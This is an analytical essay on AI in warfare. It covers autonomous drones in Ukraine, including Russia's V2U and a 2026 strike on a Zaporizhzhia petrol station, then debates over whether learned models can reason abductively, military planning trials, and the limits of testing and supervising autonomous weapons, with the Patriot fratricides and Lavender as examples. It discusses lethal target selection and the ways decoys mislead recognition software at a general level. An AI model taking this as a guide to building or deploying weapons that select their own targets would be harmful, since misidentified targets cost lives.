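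The evidence is much less informative about whether a learned model can choose targets. In terminal guidance, a person has already chosen the target, and the software only has to follow it for a short time. Much of the benefit comes from not needing a radio link, which jamming can cut and which can delay the pilot's picture by two or three seconds. A tracking program with no learned parts would bring some of that benefit too. The 70–80% figure therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of target recognition, which was far lower in some tests of Project Maven.

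### Jamming and the responses to it

Electronic warfare was one of the main reasons for moving guidance onto the drone, according to *Without GPS and constant communication*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Russian units jam satellite navigation and the radio links between drones and their pilots. Ukrainian jamming sometimes disrupts Ukrainian drones too.

Jamming badly affected equipment that did not depend on machine learning. Ukraine's American-made satellite-guided artillery shells reportedly lost much of their accuracy once Russian forces began to jam the signals. Jamming also caused an early reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio to lose contact with its operators and fly shorter distances, which hurt the company's reputation. Skydio had built the drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no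 jamming.

These failures resemble distribution shift, although the jamming disrupted satellite guidance and a radio link rather than a learned model. The designers had assumed that certain conditions would continue, and an opponent changed them. Machine learning is therefore not the only technology that loses accuracy when an enemy adapts. The fairest way to test a learned system is to compare it with the alternatives under the same countermeasures. Under jamming, terminal guidance did better than a pilot with a radio.

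Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers attribute the improvement to upgraded satellite equipment.

Onboard guidance moved part of the contest from radio signals to images. Both sides use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. Armies used decoys long before drones had recognition software, so these are only partly a response to it. CSIS reports that such measures can confuse both software and people, but elsewhere it says the software detects decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. It gives no test results for either claim. Both could be true, since a model may recognise a kind of decoy that was in its training images and miss a new one.

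Developers respond by collecting new data and retraining. The kind of data they need can change greatly, as it did for the Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry. In 2022 the team trained models on video from fixed cameras along main roads to track advancing Russian vehicles. The models became less useful after the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped moving freely along most roads. The team then had to work with drone video, in which the angle, resolution and size of objects vary much more. It built a large labelled collection and a separate test set that includes tanks in different colours, under nets and hidden in bushes. It also found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one.

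Combat can supply training data for drones' AI. In May 2025 a Ukrainian expert, Serhii Beskrestnov, said that Russia was using 30 to 50 of its new V2U attack drones a day and training their AI in the process, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that analysts think Russia is using its recent attacks in daylight, when drones are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

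Civilians in Zaporizhzhia have also begun to adapt by covering objects that they think Russian drones can recognise, according to the Slovenian news report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. Whether this works is unknown.

### How long an advantage lasts

Measuring how quickly an advantage fades would require monthly hit rates, which neither side publishes. In the scattered examples available, advantages took from about a week to about two years to fade.

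The shortest time comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that uses a learned model to identify drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, not counting the training itself. It then updates all the stations remotely. CSIS doesn't report how much worse detection is in the meantime. The team can probably label the recordings quickly because a drone's type becomes clear soon after it reaches its target. Attacks on vehicles far behind the front don't provide such reliable labels.

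CSIS reports that each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks. Encrypted software takes longer to copy, and CSIS concludes that encryption helps Ukraine keep its lead. Russia changed the V2U over a few months. V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained equipment for communicating over mobile networks, which was missing from those recovered in October and November. Skydio took much longer to develop a drone that could resist jamming, and its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 as they worked on it.

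These times are only roughly comparable, because the week is for collecting data on one new sound, while the two years cover the design of a new aircraft. Still, they suggest that retraining can be much faster than replacing equipment, which is an advantage of learned systems. But retraining helps only if the new data show what has changed, and it may have to be repeated whenever the enemy makes another change.

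CSIS's hit rates are the oldest figures and therefore the least reliable guide to current performance. They describe drones from 2024 or earlier, when few carried terminal guidance and Russian forces had little reason to prepare for it. The current rate could be lower because Russian forces have since had about two years to respond, or higher because the software has improved.

### The V2U

CSIS's account of the war up to the end of 2024 states that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because AI was not good enough, but at least one claim contradicts this. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten drones towards Russian lines near Bakhmut in 2024, with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and that they killed two soldiers. This was a single test, and the main source is the company that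 made the drones. McAuliffe adds that other reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, so it is unclear whether they selected the targets.

The evidence of full autonomy is stronger for the V2U, a drone that appeared in early 2025. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian analysts found that the V2U carried a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. Once Russia had removed the drone's communication equipment, no operator could have steered it after launch.

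That doesn't prove that the drone selects its own targets, because it could simply fly to a stored location. Bondar also relies on a report that in May 2025 a group of seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. If the report is accurate, this looks like target selection. But the attack happened before the later design appeared, and V2Us recovered in June and July still had a means of communication, so an operator might have redirected the group. It therefore seems right to call autonomous target selection likely rather than proven.

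The 2026 CSIS paper calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy. These statements are compatible if they use different standards. An end-to-end system would receive only a goal, then plan its route, find a target and decide how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is less demanding, and a crude drone that attacks the first vehicle it recognises in a given area would meet it.

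Nobody outside Russia seems to know how accurate the V2U is. At Beskrestnov's estimate of 30 to 50 a day, Russia would launch 900 to 1,500 in a month. That would be enough to estimate an error rate fairly precisely, but only if someone established what each drone hit. Without such records, the drone's continued use shows only that Russian commanders consider it worth launching. Bondar writes that they have kept developing it despite civilian casualties, so they may be willing to accept many wrong targets.

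### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then chose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

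The investigators reached this conclusion partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six was not transmitting radio signals. The drones also carried a small commercial Nvidia computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found stored images of the terrain on it, as well as code indicating which objects the drone was trained to attack.

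The code is the most important evidence because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route. But the public has only a description of the code from investigators who were all on the Ukrainian side. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its products. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in Rzeczpospolita's article. Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, though according to Rzeczpospolita her assessment depends on the findings being confirmed.

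Even if every detail is right, people disagree about how autonomous the drone was. Kramer describes it as guided entirely by AI. McAuliffe calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, because people had selected the petrol station and the software chose only where to strike it. The answer depends on whether the "target" was the station or a tank within it. It would also help to know whether the drone would have searched elsewhere if it had found no tank there, because that would have given the software far more control over who was in danger.

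The strike is also weak evidence about target recognition. The drone crashed into a wall on its way to the station, so it may have recognised the tanks correctly and failed to reach them. A Ukrainian drone expert told the newspaper that the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality. This could have left it poorly prepared for a real street, but no published evidence shows that it caused the crash. Better recognition would not have removed the danger, because people had sent the drone to a civilian petrol station.

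Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, against petrol pumps, gas tanks and military recruitment centres. They don't know why Russia chose these targets. It may have chosen them because fixed objects with distinctive shapes are easier to recognise than moving vehicles whose crews try to hide them. If so, success in these tests would be little evidence of how well the drones would perform against military vehicles. The number of drones tested and the share that hit their intended targets are not public.

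Russia has since extended its use of such systems, and on 2 December 2026 it attacked Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who told the BBC that target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. He nevertheless expects Russia to put AI into more of its drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

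Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. He said in July 2026 that Ukraine had not mass-produced them, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from the test attacks.

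## Whether learning from data rules out military judgement

The software on drones in Ukraine recognises objects and follows them. A commander has to work out what the enemy is doing and decide how to respond. Some scholars argue that a system that learns from data will never be able to do this, however good it becomes at recognising objects.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Suppose a drone finds 12 enemy trucks carrying sections of floating bridge, parked near a quiet stretch of river. An analyst could draw three kinds of inference from this.

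In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If ten trucks each carry ten metres of bridge and the river is 100 metres wide, the trucks carry enough to span it.

Induction generalises from observed cases. If a crossing followed nine of the last ten times such trucks appeared, the analyst may expect one now.

Abduction means inferring an explanation for what someone has observed. When the analyst sees the trucks standing in the open with no tanks nearby, the enemy may intend to cross, may want to draw defenders away from somewhere else, or may only be moving equipment. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) credits the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with the term. It distinguishes weak abduction, which proposes plausible explanations, from strong abduction, which picks the best one and is also called inference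 to the best explanation. New evidence can overturn the result of either. Petrov reasoned this way in 1983 when he decided that a fault explained the five reported missiles better than an American attack did.

Bayes' rule can express the choice between explanations. Suppose that before the sighting the analyst gave a crossing a probability of 20%, a feint 10% and a routine move 70%. Trucks in plain view are likely in a feint (90%), less likely before a real crossing (30%) and rare in a routine move (5%). Multiplying each explanation's initial probability by the probability of seeing the trucks under it gives 0.06 for a crossing, 0.09 for a feint and 0.035 for a routine move. Dividing each result by their sum gives a feint 49% and a crossing 32%, so a feint is the best explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether inference to the best explanation is always a calculation of this kind.

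### Hunter and Bowen's argument

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make the most sweeping case against AI in command. They argue that decisions in war require abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that neither kind of inference can replace the other. They conclude that more data and computing power cannot remove AI's limitations in tactical or strategic command.

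The argument is most persuasive when nobody has listed the right explanation. Suppose the enemy is moving the trucks because it is about to blow up a dam upstream. The calculation above would then divide all the probability among three wrong explanations. More records of past crossings might make the three percentages more precise, but would not add the dam to the list.

In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College extend Hunter and Bowen's argument about machine learning in general to generative AI. They say generative AI tends to suppress novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances. They also quote Hunter and Bowen's view that command requires the judgement to know which kind of inference to use, and that AI lacks this judgement.

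### Objections based on the conditions of war

Other sceptics, such as Johnson, rely less on logic. He accepts that AI has had some success in commerce, healthcare and education, where he considers decisions largely linear. But he argues that command in nonlinear and uncertain conditions takes more than cheap data and inductive machine logic, because it also involves a commander's intentions, rules of engagement and moral leadership. AI hurricane forecasts show that learned models can work in nonlinear systems, so his case has to rest on uncertainty and these human responsibilities.

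In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which AI makes easier, from judgement, which includes deciding how much each outcome matters. They expect AI to do well where data are good and people agree about what they want. In war, data are often scarce and goals disputed. A model might predict whether a bridge will fall, but someone must still decide how many soldiers' lives the bridge is worth.

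Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI depends on institutions. Companies operate under the rule of law and often repeat similar transactions, whereas wars are rare and no higher authority makes both sides follow common rules. He expects armies to use AI mainly in their more institutionalised settings, and to create more formal procedures to make it work.

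These claims are weaker than Hunter and Bowen's because they allow AI to succeed where conditions are right. They also apply to some military tasks more than others. The war in Ukraine has produced a great deal of data on drone attacks, but no army has comparable data on decisions such as whether to open a second front.

### How a model learns and what it can do

Hunter and Bowen are right that commanders need abduction. The Duke of Wellington called the business of war "guessing what was at the other side of the hill", which is close to a definition of abduction. But a headquarters also does work that doesn't require it, such as calculating fuel needs and turning a division's order into orders for its battalions. The need for abduction therefore limits what AI can do in some decisions, but not in all the work of command.

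The claim that machine learning is inductive is true of training, but it doesn't follow that the trained model can only make inductive inferences. Children learn arithmetic partly from examples and can then do sums they have never seen.

Mathematics provides the clearest counterexample. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A proof is a chain of deductions, and no number of confirmed examples could have replaced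 it. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the proof was not the model's work alone. The result is still very hard to reconcile with the idea that a learned model can only generalise from past cases.

Forecasting is closer to command, because forecasters have to interpret incomplete evidence about new events. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in a forecasting contest open to people and machines. However, the organisers of such a contest write the questions and define the possible answers, whereas an analyst looking at the bridging trucks has to think of the possibilities before judging how likely each one is.

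Floridi and colleagues argue that language models do not perform abduction and only reproduce the form of human explanations. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model suggests the battery because people have so often written that. They suggest that a model that outperforms people on a reasoning test may have trained on many similar problems. This can't fully explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since no training text contained one. Their other criticism matters more to a commander. Models tend to offer an explanation even when the evidence supports none, and by default they cannot check it against the world.

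The last premise, that one kind of inference cannot replace another, is only partly right. Once the analyst had listed three explanations for the trucks, past frequencies and arithmetic were enough to choose between them. A model that has learned from accounts of thousands of campaigns might also suggest explanations that a tired staff officer would miss. The difficulty remains when the right explanation is unlike anything in the records, and logic alone can't show how often that happens in war.

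### Direct tests of abduction

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 data sets that require abduction. The models were much better at choosing explanations than at producing them. In one test based on short everyday stories, they chose the better explanation about 84% of the time, but only 38% of the explanations they wrote were judged correct. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability, because guessing helps in a choice between two answers. The judge, another language model, may also have rejected good explanations because it compared each one with a single reference answer.

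In the test most like military intelligence work, the models had to identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Each case had 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, which arrived over four to six rounds, and the model named a culprit after each round. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, it named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. The best model was right in 40% of cases after the first round and 44% after the last.

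An intelligence officer who behaved like this would be dangerous, because an enemy could plant the first clue. But the researchers did not test the strongest models available, and they switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or minimized it where they could not switch it off. They also did not compare the models with human analysts, who often cling to a first impression too.

The results also bear on Hunter and Bowen's conclusion that more data and computing power will not help. Two families of models came in several sizes, and in both the larger models identified more attackers:

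| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 | 8% | 20% | 26% |

With 50 cases per model, the individual figures are imprecise, but in both families the larger models made better first guesses. Larger models take more computing power to train and run, so more computing power does seem to help with the first guess. It did not make the models more likely to revise that guess, and none of these six models was right more often at the end than after the first round. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) concludes that abductive reasoning in language models is still at an early stage. This fits these results, but it is a much weaker claim than that such reasoning is impossible.

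### The War College trials

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, has tried language models in several exercises. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) present one of these exercises as evidence that machines cannot reason abductively. On 1 July 2025, student strategists used Scale AI's Donovan system to help draw up American responses to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan's output mentioned it, but the lead facilitator noticed the omission.

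This is weak evidence of a limit specific to machines, because the students missed Taiwan as well. The facilitator remarked that students had been leaving it out of their proposals since it stopped being a popular topic in the news, so the facilitator caught the mistake partly by induction from earlier classes. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Their other example is more about how people use machine advice. On 18 July 2025, a team in a war game set in the Pacific asked the Donovan software for a plan, and the plan ignored limits on resources. The players discovered the flaw after half an hour, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

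A week-long war game in May 2025 had already exposed simpler faults. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them, could not reason reliably about geography, and did not retain earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. The faults remained because the programme that paid for the licences could not pay for improvements. None of them is a failure of abduction, and connecting the model to ordinary calculating software should fix the errors in movement times.

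The models did much better in the college's most recent trial. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that three faculty panels gave four commercial models the oral examination that students take after their core courses. Examiners ask about strategy and then press the candidate with improvised questions. All four models passed without access to the course materials. Claude averaged an A, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each averaged a B+.

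The trial had only eight examiners, who all knew they were questioning an AI. The models also made mistakes that would matter to a commander. ChatGPT invented a reference to the college's curriculum, and Gemini misnamed the concept that guides joint operations and got worse as each session went on. Boyce and colleagues say the result shows strategic knowledge but not the judgement that command requires. They may be right, but the college uses the same examination to assess its officers' strategic thinking. If passing is poor evidence of a model's judgement, it is probably also weaker evidence of an officer's judgement than the college has assumed.

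### Planning trials elsewhere

In a U.S. Air Force experiment in autumn 2025, software from six companies competed against military staff at making plans, such as one to protect a drifting ship. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The software took under a minute, and the people took about 19 minutes.

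Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports important qualifications to this result. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written briefings so that its software could use them. Devising options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning, and the experiment's director said none of the tools was ready for operational use. In an earlier test, according to Breaking Defense, AI tools were faster but made subtle errors that took expertise to catch.

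Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) describes an Army brigade that had spent a year building AI into its staff work but decided against using it to devise plans. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. In an exercise in April 2026, the brigade instead used them to analyse missions and draft orders. It could send out a first warning order in under half an hour, and its battalions had their orders 72 hours early, which gave them time to rehearse. This is the commander's own account, but it counts against Johnson's claim that AI cannot usefully complement people in command.

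Lindsay's argument fits both cases well. The Air Force tool succeeded after people had put the problem into a standard form, and the brigade's models helped most with work that already followed a set procedure.

### When nobody can check the answer

Mathematical proofs and forecasts can be checked in ways that many command decisions cannot. A proof checker rejects any faulty step, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. A forecasting question has a known answer by a certain date, and a contest includes enough questions to separate skill from luck. Developers can use the results to train a model and to measure how good it is.

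Suppose a commander decides that the bridging trucks mean a crossing and sends a brigade to the river, but no crossing follows. The trucks may have been a feint, or the brigade's arrival may have persuaded the enemy to call off the attack. Both explanations fit everything the commander can see, and the answer may stay in the enemy's archives for decades. An enemy that learns how a model interprets parked trucks can also park some to mislead it, much as KataGo's opponents led it into positions that it misjudged.

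Hunter and Bowen's claim that learning from data rules out abduction is mistaken, but a narrower argument is sound. If nobody can find out which interpretations were right, developers can't train a model on the outcomes, and an army can't establish how often the model is right. More records of the same kind won't help, because they don't show which interpretations were right either. In that case, good results on proofs and forecasts are only indirect evidence of how well a model interprets an enemy's actions.

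How much this matters depends on the decision. Another drone flight can show by morning whether the trucks have moved, so an army could check thousands of such predictions. It has no comparable record for predicting whether an enemy government will negotiate or escalate after losing a city. Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about values also still holds, since even a correct explanation of the trucks doesn't determine what risks to take in response.

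The narrower argument does not show that people are better at judging an enemy's intentions, because hardly anyone scores commanders' interpretations either. An army could compare officers and models on war games in which the organisers know what the other side intends, and have the answers graded by examiners who don't know which came from a model. Past battles would be less suitable, because a model's training data may include their outcomes.

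## The argument that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on

An army that lets a weapon choose its own targets needs good reason to think that it will choose the right ones. The case against relying on such weapons combines points that critics often make separately. It has four premises:

1. Tests show a learned system to be reliable only within its operating envelope.
2. War takes the system outside that envelope.
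3. Testing cannot limit the errors the system makes there.
4. People cannot catch those errors in time.

If all four are true, a commander who launches such a weapon can't know how often it will attack the wrong thing. The weapon might still do well, but nobody would have grounds for expecting it to. The argument is more modest than Hunter and Bowen's because it doesn't depend on the idea that learning from data rules out any kind of reasoning.

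### Reliability inside the envelope

The first premise follows from the effect of distribution shift on test results. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) illustrate it in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* with a curve fitted to 11 points near a parabola. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together, but the data don't constrain it between two points that are far apart.

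The range of conditions in which a weapon works reliably can be narrower than the range its training data covers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose makers train it on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting the weapon to improve its European results, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images. A buyer therefore needs to know where the makers tested a weapon as well as what they trained it on.

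One objection is that every machine works reliably only within a limited range of conditions. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The aircraft nearly crashed because nobody had tested a condition that anyone could have foreseen, but few people would conclude from this that armies can't rely on fighters.

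The objection is right that the problem isn't unique to learned systems, but the problem is worse for them. Engineers who know that the date line caused a failure can look for the faulty code, correct it and test the correction. A learned model has no line of code for snow. Its makers can retrain it on snowy images, but this may change its answers in other conditions, so they have to retest it in those too. The premise is true, and how much it matters depends on whether a weapon will operate outside its envelope.

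### Weapons with a narrow job

Project Maven's results in snow and in the Philippines show how easily war can take a model outside the conditions in which it works reliably. But some weapons perform tasks that vary much less. A system that defends a ship against missiles, for example, monitors only the air around one vessel and fires only during an attack that lasts minutes. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with automated defences for ships, bases or vehicles that can fire unless a person stops them. These systems target objects and vehicles, not people, and their operators are close enough to disable them by hand.

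Restricting a weapon's operating time and area can greatly reduce risk. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has already located or suspects. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Suppose that each mistakes something else for an enemy radar once in every 100 hours of flight. The chance of this error is then about 0.075% on a HARM flight and 2.5% on a Harpy flight, 33 times as high. The real difference is probably larger, because the Harpy also covers more ground.

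An autonomous weapon with a narrow job is safe only in surroundings that suit that job. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode of the American Patriot air defence system to Safeguard, which the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot used similar rules at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a missile is easier to confuse with something else. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for decades, thinks automatic operation suited Safeguard's mission but not Patriot's.

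Ships can have the same problem. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, includes this as one of its four cases. "Ship defence" is therefore too broad a description of an operating envelope. It would be better to specify a stretch of open sea with no civilian air traffic, and the crew would have to switch off the automatic mode when the ship left that area.

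Most of these defences follow written rules, so their record doesn't show how well a learned model would do the same job. It does show that armies can sometimes keep a weapon's surroundings within limits, so the claim that war takes a system outside the conditions it was designed for is too general. The claim is much more convincing for a drone that searches a town for military trucks.

### Limiting errors by testing

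If an army could put an upper bound on how often a weapon will meet conditions it wasn't tested in, it could use test results to bound the overall error rate, even assuming the weapon always fails in those conditions. But it is hard to estimate how often they will occur. A navy can estimate this better for open water than an army can for a town, where the enemy has some control over what the weapon's sensors detect.

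Even a very low error rate may be too high if a weapon has many chances to make a mistake. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Scharre points out that an error rate of one in 10,000 could then lead to hundreds of attacks on friendly forces, or 200 if there were two million opportunities.

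Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. If it had two million opportunities to do so, its failure rate was one in a million. By the rule of three, testers would need three million trials without a failure to show that a system is this reliable, and even this reliability did not prevent the two losses.

Dangerous machines can also be made safe by means other than test statistics. Scharre's example is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that checks the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. In the 40 years after SUBSAFE began in 1963, it lost one, which the programme had not certified. But SUBSAFE protects submarines against seawater, which doesn't adapt to their design as an enemy can adapt to an autonomous weapon. Scharre also doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to all their autonomous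 weapons.

Without a measured limit, people's estimates may depend more on their jobs than on the evidence. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at about one in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer. A commander who asks how often a new weapon will fail could get a similar range of answers.

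The premise about testing therefore holds for most weapons that search wide areas in a land war, but not where an army can control the surroundings and run enough realistic trials.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is also the best-documented case of people failing to catch an automated weapon's errors. The two shootdowns are evidence about human supervision but not about machine learning, because Patriot followed written rules and did not learn from examples.

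In late March 2003, an air-defense battery's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed. According to Scharre, the battery was in a mode that required a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby because they wanted targets checked again before anything fired. On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher fired when it became ready. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead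 and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and it destroyed at least eight. But two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The board found that the operating procedure was mostly automatic, designed for heavy missile attacks, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so an alarm deserved suspicion even if false alarms were rare.

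Hawley thinks supervising such a system well is close to impossible. A general asked him how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who only monitor a machine lose the skills they need to take over from it, and they check it less after a long run of correct answers. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992. After the shootdowns, the Army taught crews to question the software, but he wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

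*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army developed the software. It argues that contractors had too little contact with the soldiers who would use Patriot, and that a better organisational culture would not have prevented the malfunction. If so, involving soldiers in the design would help more than telling them to be vigilant. The two explanations are compatible, since a badly designed display makes a tired operator's job harder.

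The strongest objection to this pessimism is that people did stop the errors from multiplying. Scharre notes that Patriot's operators quickly regained control after each shootdown. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission. A Patriot with no human control might have repeated the Tornado mistake whenever another aircraft looked similar.

People can sometimes prevent even the first error. Scharre recounts how an American F-15E crew in the 1999 Kosovo war used a bomb's onboard camera to steer it towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The officer had a clear picture, direct control and only one weapon to watch, conditions that an operator supervising dozens of drones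 would lack.

### Lavender and the workload in Ukraine

Supervision is harder when software finds targets faster than people can examine them. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that soldiers in the war in Gaza made only cursory checks of the people a program called Lavender had marked as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

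Lavender is directly relevant to the fourth premise, even though it is not an autonomous weapon, because human review was supposed to catch its mistakes. An opinion article about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief treats the rubber-stamping of AI recommendations in Gaza as an established fact, but the public evidence does not establish it. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle the dispute, but none are public.

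According to the same article, software from the Avengers team in Ukraine can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, and people check the results before anyone fires. That is one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst could not examine them all properly, but ten analysts on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes for each. Without knowing how many reviewers there are and how many false detections they catch, we can't tell whether their approval has become a formality.

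Losses and shortages of soldiers probably make careful review harder. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units have 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Hawley argues that supervising automated weapons takes more expertise than operating simpler ones, because the operator has to recognise the unusual cases in which the software is wrong. An army that keeps replacing its operators will struggle to build that expertise.

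Ukraine also has an interceptor, Octopus, that can destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each shot. Requiring that approval may be the wrong safeguard, because waiting for it during a mass attack might lead to more deaths than an occasional mistake would. Hawley likewise accepts near-autonomous defence against large salvos of missiles. In such cases the commander's main protection against error is the earlier decision about where and when to switch the system on, which again depends on a well-defined envelope.

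### The comparison with human soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties in war and that calling for a ban was premature. Soldiers misidentify targets, and some deliberately commit atrocities. On this view, an army should judge an autonomous weapon by whether it makes fewer serious mistakes than the people it replaces.

The 2003 invasion supports Arkin's starting point. A day after Patriot shot down the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and attacked it, destroying its radar but killing nobody. The battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft before the attack, so the incident also shows how one side's automated systems can provoke human errors.

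Nobody has published the error rates needed for a fair comparison. The figures for Project Maven and for guided drones in Ukraine don't show how often a weapon that selects its own targets would attack the wrong thing.

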